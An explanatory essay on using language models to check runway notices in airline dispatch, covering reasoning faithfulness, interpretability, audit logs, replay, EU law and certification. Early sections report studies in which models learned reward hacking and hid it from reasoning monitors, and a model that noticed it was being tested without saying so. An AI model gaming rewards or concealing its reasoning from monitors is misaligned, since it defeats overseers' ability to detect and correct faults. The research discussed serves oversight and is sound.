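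In a dispatch office, someone might similarly mention in the prompt that the captain is keen to leave tonight. If that remark made the model more likely to answer yes, its written explanation could still include only distances in metres.

Both of those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. Training can also make a model disclose less, as Google found by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

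*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. If the run began with 100 shortcuts and their number also grew by 26%, about 11 would have gone unmentioned at the start and 46 out of 126 at the end.

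In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and separate from any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google uses the result to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

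An airline could repeat the mistake with good intentions by training a model on dispatchers' ratings. If the dispatchers marked down working that looked careless, the model might learn to write tidier working without becoming any more careful.

Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading without penalising suspicious words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in 2026, reports that open models learned to cheat during training in its experiments. When the researchers added a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. A likely explanation is that the original model's reasoning described honest work, so imitating its wording kept the penalty low while the solutions changed.

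Stronger models may also need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning is less effective for catching problems with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a problem is too long for a model to solve without notes, the model has to write down its intermediate results, and a reader can learn a lot from them. But a strong model can probably do the simple arithmetic of the dispatch case without writing it down, so its written working may be least informative on the short checks that a dispatcher asks for most often.

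An engineer can test one case by changing "2,400 m remain" to "2,600 m remain" in the model's written reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes from no to yes, it depended on that line. If the answer stays no and the model has not corrected the figure, something else determined it. The test requires editing the full reasoning, so it won't work with a service that returns only summaries.

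None of these experiments measured how often a model misreports its reasons when it reads NOTAMs. They mostly tested hints and cheating, where hidden influences are easy to create and detect. Still, the results mean that clean working can't prove the answer was sound. Visible errors in the working are more useful. If the model writes that the full 2,800 m is available, the dispatcher can see the mistake and reject the answer, whatever role that line played in producing it.

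### How far researchers can read the calculation

If a model's written explanation of its answer is unreliable, the alternative is to examine the calculation that produced the answer. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt.

The field's largest ambition was to explain a network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they produce each behaviour. Lindsey writes that this was the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team until its priorities shifted over the past year. The team found this goal difficult to achieve and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision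 for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the more successful newer methods, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so leaving important information out of the description lowers the reward.

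The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so in writing. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents given the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them.

Such a tool could suggest to an investigator whether the activations contained information about the shortened runway when the model wrote "Yes". If that information was absent, the fault probably lay in how the model read the notice, but if it was present, the investigator would still have to find out why it didn't affect the answer. A language model writes the descriptions, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description could get the topic right and a detail wrong, such as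 the runway or the hours. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

These tools need access to the model's internals, so publishing the weights does help here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for several open models. An airline that rents a closed model would have to ask the provider to investigate its own product.

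Some researchers are more optimistic about the original ambition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the company Goodfire, argues that most individual neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had concluded otherwise from cases such as a neuron in an older image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of that confusion to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

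Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) gives this view some practical support. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. But understanding individual neurons falls far short of explaining a decision. Shone and Dunlap also report that models store facts across many neurons, so tracing the influence of a single NOTAM would require combining evidence from many of them.

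### The argument from opacity

The case against using a black box in operations is usually brief:

1. An accountable decision needs its true reasons.
2. A black box cannot supply the true reasons for its output.
3. Therefore a black box may not inform an accountable decision.

Premise 2 is only partly right. Rerunning a case with one notice removed at a time gives engineers some of the causal information that EASA wants them to have, without requiring them to inspect the model's internals. The results are harder to interpret when several notices support the same answer. If one NOTAM closes the runway and another closes the whole airport, the answer stays no when either is removed, so neither appears to matter. Testing every combination of 30 notices would take 2^30 runs, more than a billion. So a tester can often find some of the reasons for an answer but can rarely be sure of having found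 them all.

Premise 1 would rule out much human judgement. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Experts reconstruct their reasons too, and the Melbourne investigators had to rely largely on what the pilots remembered about their briefings.

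A dispatcher is still accountable, because other people can check whether the facts available at the time justified the release, even without a perfect account of the dispatcher's reasoning. By that standard, an answer that correctly compares 2,450 m with 2,400 m justifies a "no" even if the model didn't use that comparison to reach it.

The comparison with people has limits, though. Dispatchers train on the same procedures and tend to make mistakes that their colleagues recognise, so an airline has some idea of what to guard against. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident also needs to know the causes, and a justification that happens to fit the documents won't identify them. Premise 1 is therefore much more convincing for investigations than for the release of a single flight.

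Another objection to requiring explanations comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked, and London argues that doctors can reasonably judge AI in the same way. People also trust instruments they don't understand. A dispatcher can use a temperature reading without knowing how the sensor works, because somebody has calibrated it.

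This is a strong argument against demanding an explanation in every case, but it depends on the tested item staying the same. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, and a technician can check a thermometer at points across its whole range. A new version of a language model is more like a new drug, and the ways an airport might word a NOTAM don't fall on a scale that a tester could check at intervals. Good results can replace an explanation only if the operator keeps using the version it tested and the test notices resemble those it receives.

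The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to relying on black boxes when a readable model would do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If the explanations are right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which ones are wrong.

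Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

That evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful fields, and reading NOTAMs is a different task. In Liu and colleagues' tests, language models were far more accurate on runway notices than pattern-matching rules, so insisting on readable rules would have greatly reduced accuracy. Once the distance has been extracted from the notice, Rudin's argument applies fully, because explicit rules can compare two distances perfectly and a language model can't do better.

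The conclusion also needs a premise connecting the dispatcher's decision, in premise 1, to the model's output, in premise 2. A black box could inform an accountable decision if the dispatcher's reasons did not depend on how it worked. When the model answers no and cites the NOTAM, it has only helped the dispatcher find the notice. The dispatcher can then read the notice, do the calculation and refuse the flight on that basis.

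A yes is harder to justify in this way because it also depends on the notices the model doesn't mention. Unless the dispatcher checks those too, the decision to release the aircraft rests partly on the model having found nothing else. The argument from opacity is strongest here, and a better explanation from the model would not answer it. A dispatcher who doesn't check the remaining notices needs good evidence of how rarely this version of the model misses one.

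## Audit records: what is needed to reconstruct a decision

A decision is auditable if an outsider can later reconstruct it from the operator's records. Auditability is different from determinism. If a model's reply to the 22:30 question varies from run to run, but the airline stores every prompt and reply, an investigator can still read the exact "Yes" that the dispatcher received, even if the model would have answered "No" on most other runs. If another model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but the airline stored none of its replies and has since deleted that version, nobody can find out what it answered.

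Determinism does help an auditor in one way, by letting an engineer with the same prompt, model, settings and hardware regenerate a lost reply or check that nobody has altered a stored one. But storing the original reply takes a few kilobytes and doesn't require keeping an old server running.

### What the record must hold

| Item | In the dispatch case | What an investigator couldn't tell without it |
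|---|---|---|
| Question | The dispatcher's words, any instructions the airline's software added, and the time | Whether the dispatcher asked about 21:50 or 22:30 |
| Model and settings | The exact version, the temperature and seed, and the software that ran the model | Which system to test for the same fault |
| Retrieved passages | The text and serial number of the NOTAM, and the equipment-list entry with its revision number | Whether the model received the notice, and whether the 150 m penalty was current |
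| Tool calls | The values sent to the rules engine, and its reply | Whether a wrong number went into the calculation or came out of it |
| Output | The full reply as the dispatcher saw it, with any written working | Whether the answer mentioned the NOTAM |
| The person's decision | Whether the dispatcher released the flight, when, and on what grounds | Whether the answer influenced the release at all |

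The record needs the text of each passage as well as a reference to it. A NOTAM's serial number is of little use if the notice has expired and the airline can no longer retrieve it. A hash, a short code that software computes from a text, can show that the text has changed but can't be used to recover the original. The record should also include the notices in force that evening that the search did not pass to the model.

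These records take little space. At 200 kilobytes per check and one check per flight, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would store about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Logs often leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from the way people delegate work to a system and supervise it. In the dispatch case, a log might show a correct "No" followed by a departure. Without an entry from the dispatcher, an investigator couldn't tell whether the dispatcher had overruled the model, arranged for a longer runway or never read the reply.

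### Replay and its levels

Replay means running a recorded case again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. If an engineer reruns the dispatch case the next morning with live data, the notice about the shortened runway may have expired, and the model may correctly answer "Yes". To test the model itself, the engineer has to freeze the data, so that each tool returns what it returned the night before. Even then, the model may make a tool call it didn't make the first time, such as one for the wind. The record contains no reply to that call, so the engineer needs a rule for such cases, such as stopping the run and marking it unresolved.

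Two runs can also match at one level and differ at another.

| Level of comparison | Two runs match if | A difference it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Both answer "No" | Only one run looked up the NOTAMs |
| Set of tools | They used the same tools | One run repeated a lookup or changed the order |
| Sequence of tools | They used the same tools in the same order | One run looked up the wrong runway |
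| Sequence with inputs | The requests were also the same | The NOTAM service returned a different list |
| Sequence with inputs and results | The replies were also the same | The model drew a different conclusion from them |

If two runs make the same sequence of tool calls with the same inputs, they also match when only the tools are compared. Runs that use the same tools can still reach different decisions, so an auditor has to compare both the tools and the decisions.

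### Financial agents that repeat a decision but not the steps

The most detailed evidence on these levels comes from finance. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents, models that choose and call tools over several steps. In one task, the agent investigated a transaction alert and decided whether to dismiss it, investigate further or escalate it. In the other, it handled an error in financial data by repairing it, passing it to a person or quarantining it. Each task had 50 invented cases. The runs covered 12 configurations, each combining a model and its provider with one task. Five of these configurations show the range.

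| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision every time | Same set of tools every time | Same sequence of tools every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, data errors | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

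Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 42 of the 50 data-error cases, but it used the same tools in the same order on only 13. On three alerts, GPT-OSS-20B followed the same tool sequence in every run but still changed its decision.

These percentages count the cases on which every run agreed, so they depend on the number of runs. Suppose a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that all runs agree is then

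three runs: 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.729 + 0.001 = 73%

eight runs: 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ = 43%.

A system that is equally stable in both tests has more chances to change its answer in the longer one. This affects the first two rows of the results, where both models gave the same answer in every run for 84% of cases. If every case were equally unstable and had only two possible answers, Claude Sonnet 4 would give its usual answer about 94% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B about 98%. Under the same assumptions, Claude Sonnet 4 would have given the same answer in all of eight runs for about 63% of cases. Real cases vary, and a few difficult ones may account for most of the changes, so the actual drop from 84% would probably be smaller.

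In one case from the data-error task, a trade had a negative price. All three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. That difference could matter more to an operator than a changed label.

The study's logs have gaps that an airline should try to avoid. When the test software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's reply, it filled in the last option on its list, which for data errors was "quarantine". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made, so the three matching answers about the negative price may not all have come from the model. The software also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions varied and left the tool results empty. For the Claude models, it logged a temperature of zero although it had never sent a temperature setting. An airline's log could contain the same mistake if the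 software copied settings from a configuration file instead of the request.

The current text of *Replayable Financial Agents* claims less than an earlier abstract, which covered 74 configurations and reported that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were 100% deterministic. The abstract also reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and "faithfulness", meaning that an answer rests on the evidence. The current text omits the correlation and explains that the faithfulness score recorded only whether a decision matched the expected label. It also excludes a third task whose totals and labels were inconsistent. The remaining results contradict the claim about small models, since GPT-OSS-20B changed its decision on 14% of the alerts and 16% of the data errors.

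Newer models show a similar gap between decisions and steps. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026, this time recording the inputs and results of every tool call. The score was the share of runs that matched the most common result for each case, averaged across cases. It isn't comparable to the 84% above, and with three runs it can't fall below 33%.

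| Model | Decision | Sequence of tools | Sequence with inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

On one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem in all three runs. But in the first run it searched the history of earlier repairs with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. A log that recorded only tool names would not show this difference. In the dispatch case, the equivalent would be a NOTAM search that returned an empty list because it used the wrong runway. Some of the variation is harmless, because the comparison also counts a reworded explanation as a difference.

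Logs from repeated runs can also match and still be incomplete. In a separate experiment with two small models, Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs and deleted the first tool call from each, then all the calls. Agreement between repeated runs stayed perfect because their logs all had the same gap. A check for required tools caught only 24 of the 48 incomplete logs, because the tools were optional in the other 24. Comparing each log with a second record, made as each call finished, caught all 48. The same process produced both records, so a fault in it could have affected both. An airline could get a more independent second record from the NOTAM service, if the service keeps its own list of requests.

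### What hosted services make hard

An airline that rents a model can log everything it sends and receives, but not what the provider does in between. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change while their version identifiers stay the same, so two records with the same model name may refer to different systems. In *DFAH-Bench*, the providers' replies carried the model names that Khatchadourian had requested, but contained nothing that could be used to verify which weights had produced them.

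The airline could look for unannounced changes by sending the provider the same 200 old cases every night. Server load alone will change a few answers. In the test by Xin and colleagues, it changed 2.5% of Qwen3-30B's answers, which would be five cases in 200. Twenty changed answers would be good evidence of another cause. A change that affected only notices about shortened runways could still go undetected unless the 200 cases included several of them.

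Providers also retire old models. When that happens, the airline still has its records but can't replay them or test whether the same fault affected other flights. A provider could easily retire a model before an investigation ends. For example, the ATSB didn't publish its report on the Melbourne take-offs of September 2023 until 2025.

The provider's system prompt is the set of instructions it adds before the customer's text. If the provider changes a sentence in it, the replies may change while everything in the airline's log stays the same. An airline could ask for a contract that gives it a copy of these instructions, notice of any change and continued access to old versions. If it runs a model with published weights on its own machines, it can keep a copy of the weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-8B. For an exact replay, it would also have to keep the software and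 a matching GPU.

Researchers have had trouble reproducing one another's work with hosted models. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI's models and published supporting materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. Most of the papers failed because materials were missing, so the check can't show how often changes to the models were to blame. An operator that keeps records only for its own use may well leave out more than these researchers, who chose to publish their materials.

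### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events that help people identify risks, identify substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. It doesn't mention prompts, retrieved passages or model versions, so a provider could argue that a much less detailed log than the one in the table complies.

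These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the earlier date could apply to a nuclear plant.

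The Act affects airlines indirectly. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, into account when it writes detailed rules under the EU's aviation regulation. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to more parts of that regulation, including those on air operations. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response, but they had not been adopted as of September 2026.

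The duty applies to AI systems that are safety components, which may include a dispatch tool. The European Union now defines a safety component as one that serves a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the amendment's introduction, a tool meant solely to assist users has no safety function. A vendor could describe its dispatch tool that way, but the tool could still qualify under the second part of the definition, because a wrong "Yes" about a short runway could endanger everyone on board.

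Where the Act applies directly, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

Existing aviation rules set shorter retention periods and apply to documents rather than software. In the United States, 14 CFR 121.695 requires airlines to keep the dispatch release, flight plan and load manifest for at least three months. In the EU, ORO.MLR.115 sets a three-month period for the operational flight plan and for NOTAM briefings edited by the operator. A model-written summary of the notices would probably count as an edited briefing. Neither rule explicitly requires operators to keep prompts, model versions or records of tool calls.

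Three months is a short time to find a fault that nobody noticed when it occurred. After an accident, investigators can secure the records. But if an engineer discovers in December that a June update made the model overlook notices in one country's format, the airline may already have deleted the records of the summer's flights and be unable to count the wrong answers. An airline that uses a model therefore has good reason to keep its records longer than the law requires.

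### What an accident investigator could learn

If a wrong "Yes" led to an accident, an investigator with a complete record could follow the NOTAM through the system. If it wasn't among the notices in force, the data feed failed. If it was there but never reached the model, the search failed. If the model received it and still sent 2,800 m to the rules engine, the model failed to apply it. If the engine received 2,400 m and 2,450 m and returned "Yes", the rule was wrong.

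If the Melbourne crews had used a model to prepare their briefings, a record on the airline's servers would have survived the onward flights, unlike the cockpit voice recordings. It could have shown whether the model's reply mentioned the shortened runway, but not whether the pilots took in what they read.

An investigator also can't easily tell from the text alone how a dispatcher understood an answer. *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, treats a model's outputs as evidence to examine after the event, without trying to explain how the model works internally. In the study, people rated 240 replies to prompts about decisions, many from naval settings, on qualities such as plausibility and how clearly a reply conveyed its basis. Agreement between raters was poor, from 0.04 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Few pairs of raters had judged the same replies,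 so the figures are rough. Still, an investigator who finds a reply clear shouldn't assume that the dispatcher did, and should interview the dispatcher as well as read the log.

The record also can't establish why a notice in the model's input didn't affect its answer, since the model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined that answer. Replaying the case can narrow the possibilities. Suppose an investigator runs it 100 times with the original data and gets 97 noes and 3 yeses. This suggests that the fault is rare and that earlier testing could easily have missed it, because ten runs of the same case would have had about a 74% chance of producing only noes. The 97 noes are not a reason to doubt that the model gave the recorded "Yes".

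An investigator also has to be able to read the log. Ireland's air accident investigator, the AAIU (2025), had difficulty handling the raw data from a flight data recorder during one investigation. Since 2021, European guidance on certifying large helicopters has called for documentation that explains how to decode such data, but this helps only with later certifications. A log of model calls may contain field names and codes that only the vendor understands, so an airline should get the definitions when it buys the system.

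## Assurance: what evidence a regulator needs before approval

A complete log helps an investigator study a wrong "Yes" after the flight, but a regulator has to decide beforehand whether the system may advise on real flights. Assurance is the evidence for that decision, and it should show that the system performs its intended function safely within declared limits.

### How conventional software earns approval

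For software aboard aircraft, engineers normally produce this evidence by following DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that regulators accept. The amount of work it requires depends on the worst harm a software failure could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
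| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | No set amount |

The last column describes structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have run. It would expose the mistake in the careless rule from the dispatch case, which applied the NOTAM only if the departure time was both later than 22:00 and earlier than 04:00. No time meets both conditions, so no test could run the line that subtracts 400 m, and even at level C the tester would have to find out why.

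Once the programmer has changed "and" to "or", level A requires three tests. A departure at 22:30 meets only the first condition, one at 02:00 meets only the second, and one at noon meets neither. Comparing each night departure with the noon one shows that either condition can change the outcome by itself.

Tests also have to match what the program is for. Requirement traceability links each requirement to its code and tests. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the four layers these links run through at level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. In the dispatch case, the top layer might require the program to refuse a departure when the aircraft needs more runway than is available. A lower layer would define when a NOTAM is in force, and a line of code would compare the times. An auditor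 can follow the links down to check that every requirement was implemented, and back up to find any code without a requirement, which counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

The evidence must also demonstrate the property the applicant cites it for, and it must withstand review by someone who did not produce it. A test in which the program refuses the 22:30 departure doesn't prove that the program applied the NOTAM unless it also approves the 21:50 departure.

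DO-178C covers airborne software, and ground-based air traffic systems have their own standards. A program in an airline's dispatch office normally falls under neither, and the regulator supervises it through the airline's own approval. The assurance levels in these standards still matter for dispatch software because the new proposals for AI build on them.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

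An airline can write the same requirement for a language model and run the same tests, but it cannot supply the layers between them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes how the training process produces a detailed design that people can't directly understand or directly trace to what the system is supposed to do. For example, no engineer can point to the weights that implement "a NOTAM counts if it is in force at departure time".

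Tracing the implementation back to the requirements fails as well. The model that reads NOTAMs can also write poetry, which is not part of any dispatch requirement. By the logic of DO-178C, most of what a general-purpose model can do is unintended functionality. A small network trained only to read runway notices would have much less of it, although its weights would be just as hard to trace.

Structural coverage also loses its value. Generating one token runs almost all of the code that operates the network, because the same few operations repeat with different numbers. A single prompt on an unrelated subject could therefore come close to full statement coverage without testing anything about runways. Code coverage doesn't measure the model's weights, because they are data, but what the model does with a notice depends on them.

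Zietsman proposes applying the old discipline to the written instructions that govern a model. The instructions are fixed, unlike the model's behaviour, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, name the evidence for each claim and set conditions under which they expire. This review would be useful because vague instructions cause avoidable errors. But an instruction such as "apply every NOTAM in force at departure" shows only what the airline wants, and the reviewer still needs evidence that the model does it.

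### Whether the rules require determinism

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, describes the general rules for aircraft equipment as performance-based, meaning that a system must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard. These rules don't explicitly require determinism, which language models are criticized for lacking. EASA similarly asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

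The older guidance in DO-178B allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic software tools. The standards now being prepared for AI move away from this requirement. Zietsman describes the joint SAE and EUROCAE draft as shifting from functional determinism to statistical limits on performance.

Nondeterminism, which Zietsman also cites as the reason DO-178C fails for AI, is only a partial explanation. In the EASA report that Zietsman quotes, the problem is instead that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A network that returned identical text every time would still have that problem, because training on examples doesn't guarantee how it will handle a new one.

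Determinism makes test results easier to reproduce, but the rules require behaviour that an applicant can predict and verify. An airline could run a repeatable model and still be unable to predict how it will treat a new notice.

### How many clean trials a failure rate needs

Without a chain from requirements to code, an applicant has to rely more on testing. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

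e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If a model answers correctly for all 200 test flights, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15 wrong answers a day at an airline with 1,000 daily departures.

| Upper bound to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 checks a day |
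|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 to about 474,000. If the engineers change the system to fix the fault, they have a different system and the count should start again.

Aviation guidance puts the acceptable probability of a failure that would destroy an aircraft at about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing by testing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system and 340 years with a thousand.

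Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of such software in any practical time. Combining several independently written programs doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take a similar amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for t hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running for another t hours without failing is only about one half.

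This is why DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Engineers use the requirements, reviews, traceability and coverage to argue that design errors are very unlikely, instead of testing a flight control program for three billion hours. Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional programs, which have this other evidence. A language model lacks much of it, so the applicant has to rely most heavily on testing, even though testing reaches its practical limit before the other kinds of evidence do.

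The dispatch case requires less evidence, because nobody would need to show a failure rate of one in a billion for the model alone. Suppose that 1 flight in 100 has a critical notice, meaning one that should change the answer from yes to no. A wrong yes can happen only on those flights, so if the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 critical notices, fewer than 1 flight in 100,000 gets a wrong yes. Showing that the miss rate is that low takes 3,000 trials without a miss on flights with a critical notice. It would take about 300,000 ordinary flights to find that many, so a tester can finish much sooner by collecting them from the airline's archive. The rate for all flights then depends on the estimate of 1 in 100 being right.

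### What counts as a representative trial

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble future use. For a program that compares two distances, a tester can describe future use by listing the ranges of the inputs. Open-ended questions have no such ranges. A dispatcher may ask "Can it go at 22:30?", paste in an email from the airport, or ask whether swapping two aircraft would solve the problem. Testers cannot sample from a complete list of possible questions because none exists. Last year's questions are an imperfect substitute because dispatchers will ask different things once they have the tool.

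Trials also have to be independent. Checking forty departures a night for a month against one notice about night-time runway works would give 1,200 trials. But if the model interprets the notice correctly once, it will probably do so the other 1,199 times, so the tester has learned about only one wording. Rewording the notice helps, but 200 paraphrases by the same tester may share phrasing that doesn't appear in a foreign airport's notices.

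Testers also need a way to recognise failures. A program can check a yes-or-no answer against a decision that experts have already made. But an open-ended briefing may omit one notice out of thirty, and a reviewer would have to read all thirty to find the omission. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 briefings would take 25,000 hours. A second model could do the reading, but if it overlooks the same kind of notice as the first, the test record will omit those failures.

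The system also has to stay the same while the evidence is collected. An airline that makes 1,000 checks a day and accepts a new model version every month collects about 30,000 trials per version. Even if every trial finishes without an error, the bound never gets below 1 in 10,000, unless the airline can justify carrying over results from the old version.

### EASA's answer: levels, learning assurance and a declared domain

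EASA first asks how much authority the AI has. The table's descriptions follow EASA and the more detailed account in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The dispatch examples are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in a dispatch office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information without a direct user or a link to a decision | Sorts last year's notices by airport |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Highlights the notice about the runway |
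| 1B | Helps a person choose | Advises that the flight may not depart |
| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it and can override it | Files a new flight plan unless the dispatcher stops it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Releases flights by itself |

Operational decision support is Level 1, but the level describes only how work is divided between the person and the AI. An adviser at Level 1B can still contribute to an accident. A separate assurance level, equivalent to the A to E levels of conventional software, reflects how much harm a failure could do.

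EASA proposed learning assurance, which examines the training data and the learning process instead of tracing code. In 2021, EASA identified the main difficulty as showing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it has not seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). The applicant has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, and then verify the trained model separately. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and learning, making the process W-shaped.

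This suits a network that an aircraft manufacturer trains on its own runway photographs. An airline that rents a general-purpose model usually can't inspect the training data, let alone show that the data represent the airline's notices. The airline can build a representative test set, which covers the verification half of the W but leaves much of the learning half to the vendor.

The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions under which an AI component is meant to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA treats this domain, together with a broader one for the whole system, as a "proxy" for traceability. Although nobody can trace an output to the rule that produced it, the applicant can show that it arose under conditions that the declared domain covers and the tests sampled. For the dispatch case, the domain might be departure checks for one aircraft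 type at 60 named airports, with up to 40 English notices in the standard format.

A declared domain provides weaker evidence than the requirements tracing it replaces. Tracing reveals when a requirement is missing from the code. But a model can still fail somewhere inside a fully declared domain, and only a test at that point will reveal the failure. According to the same account, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims for uncertainty that is bounded and managed.

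Software must also detect when a case falls outside the domain. It can easily check the airport, the aircraft type and the number of notices, but deciding whether a notice is worded like those in the tests is much harder.

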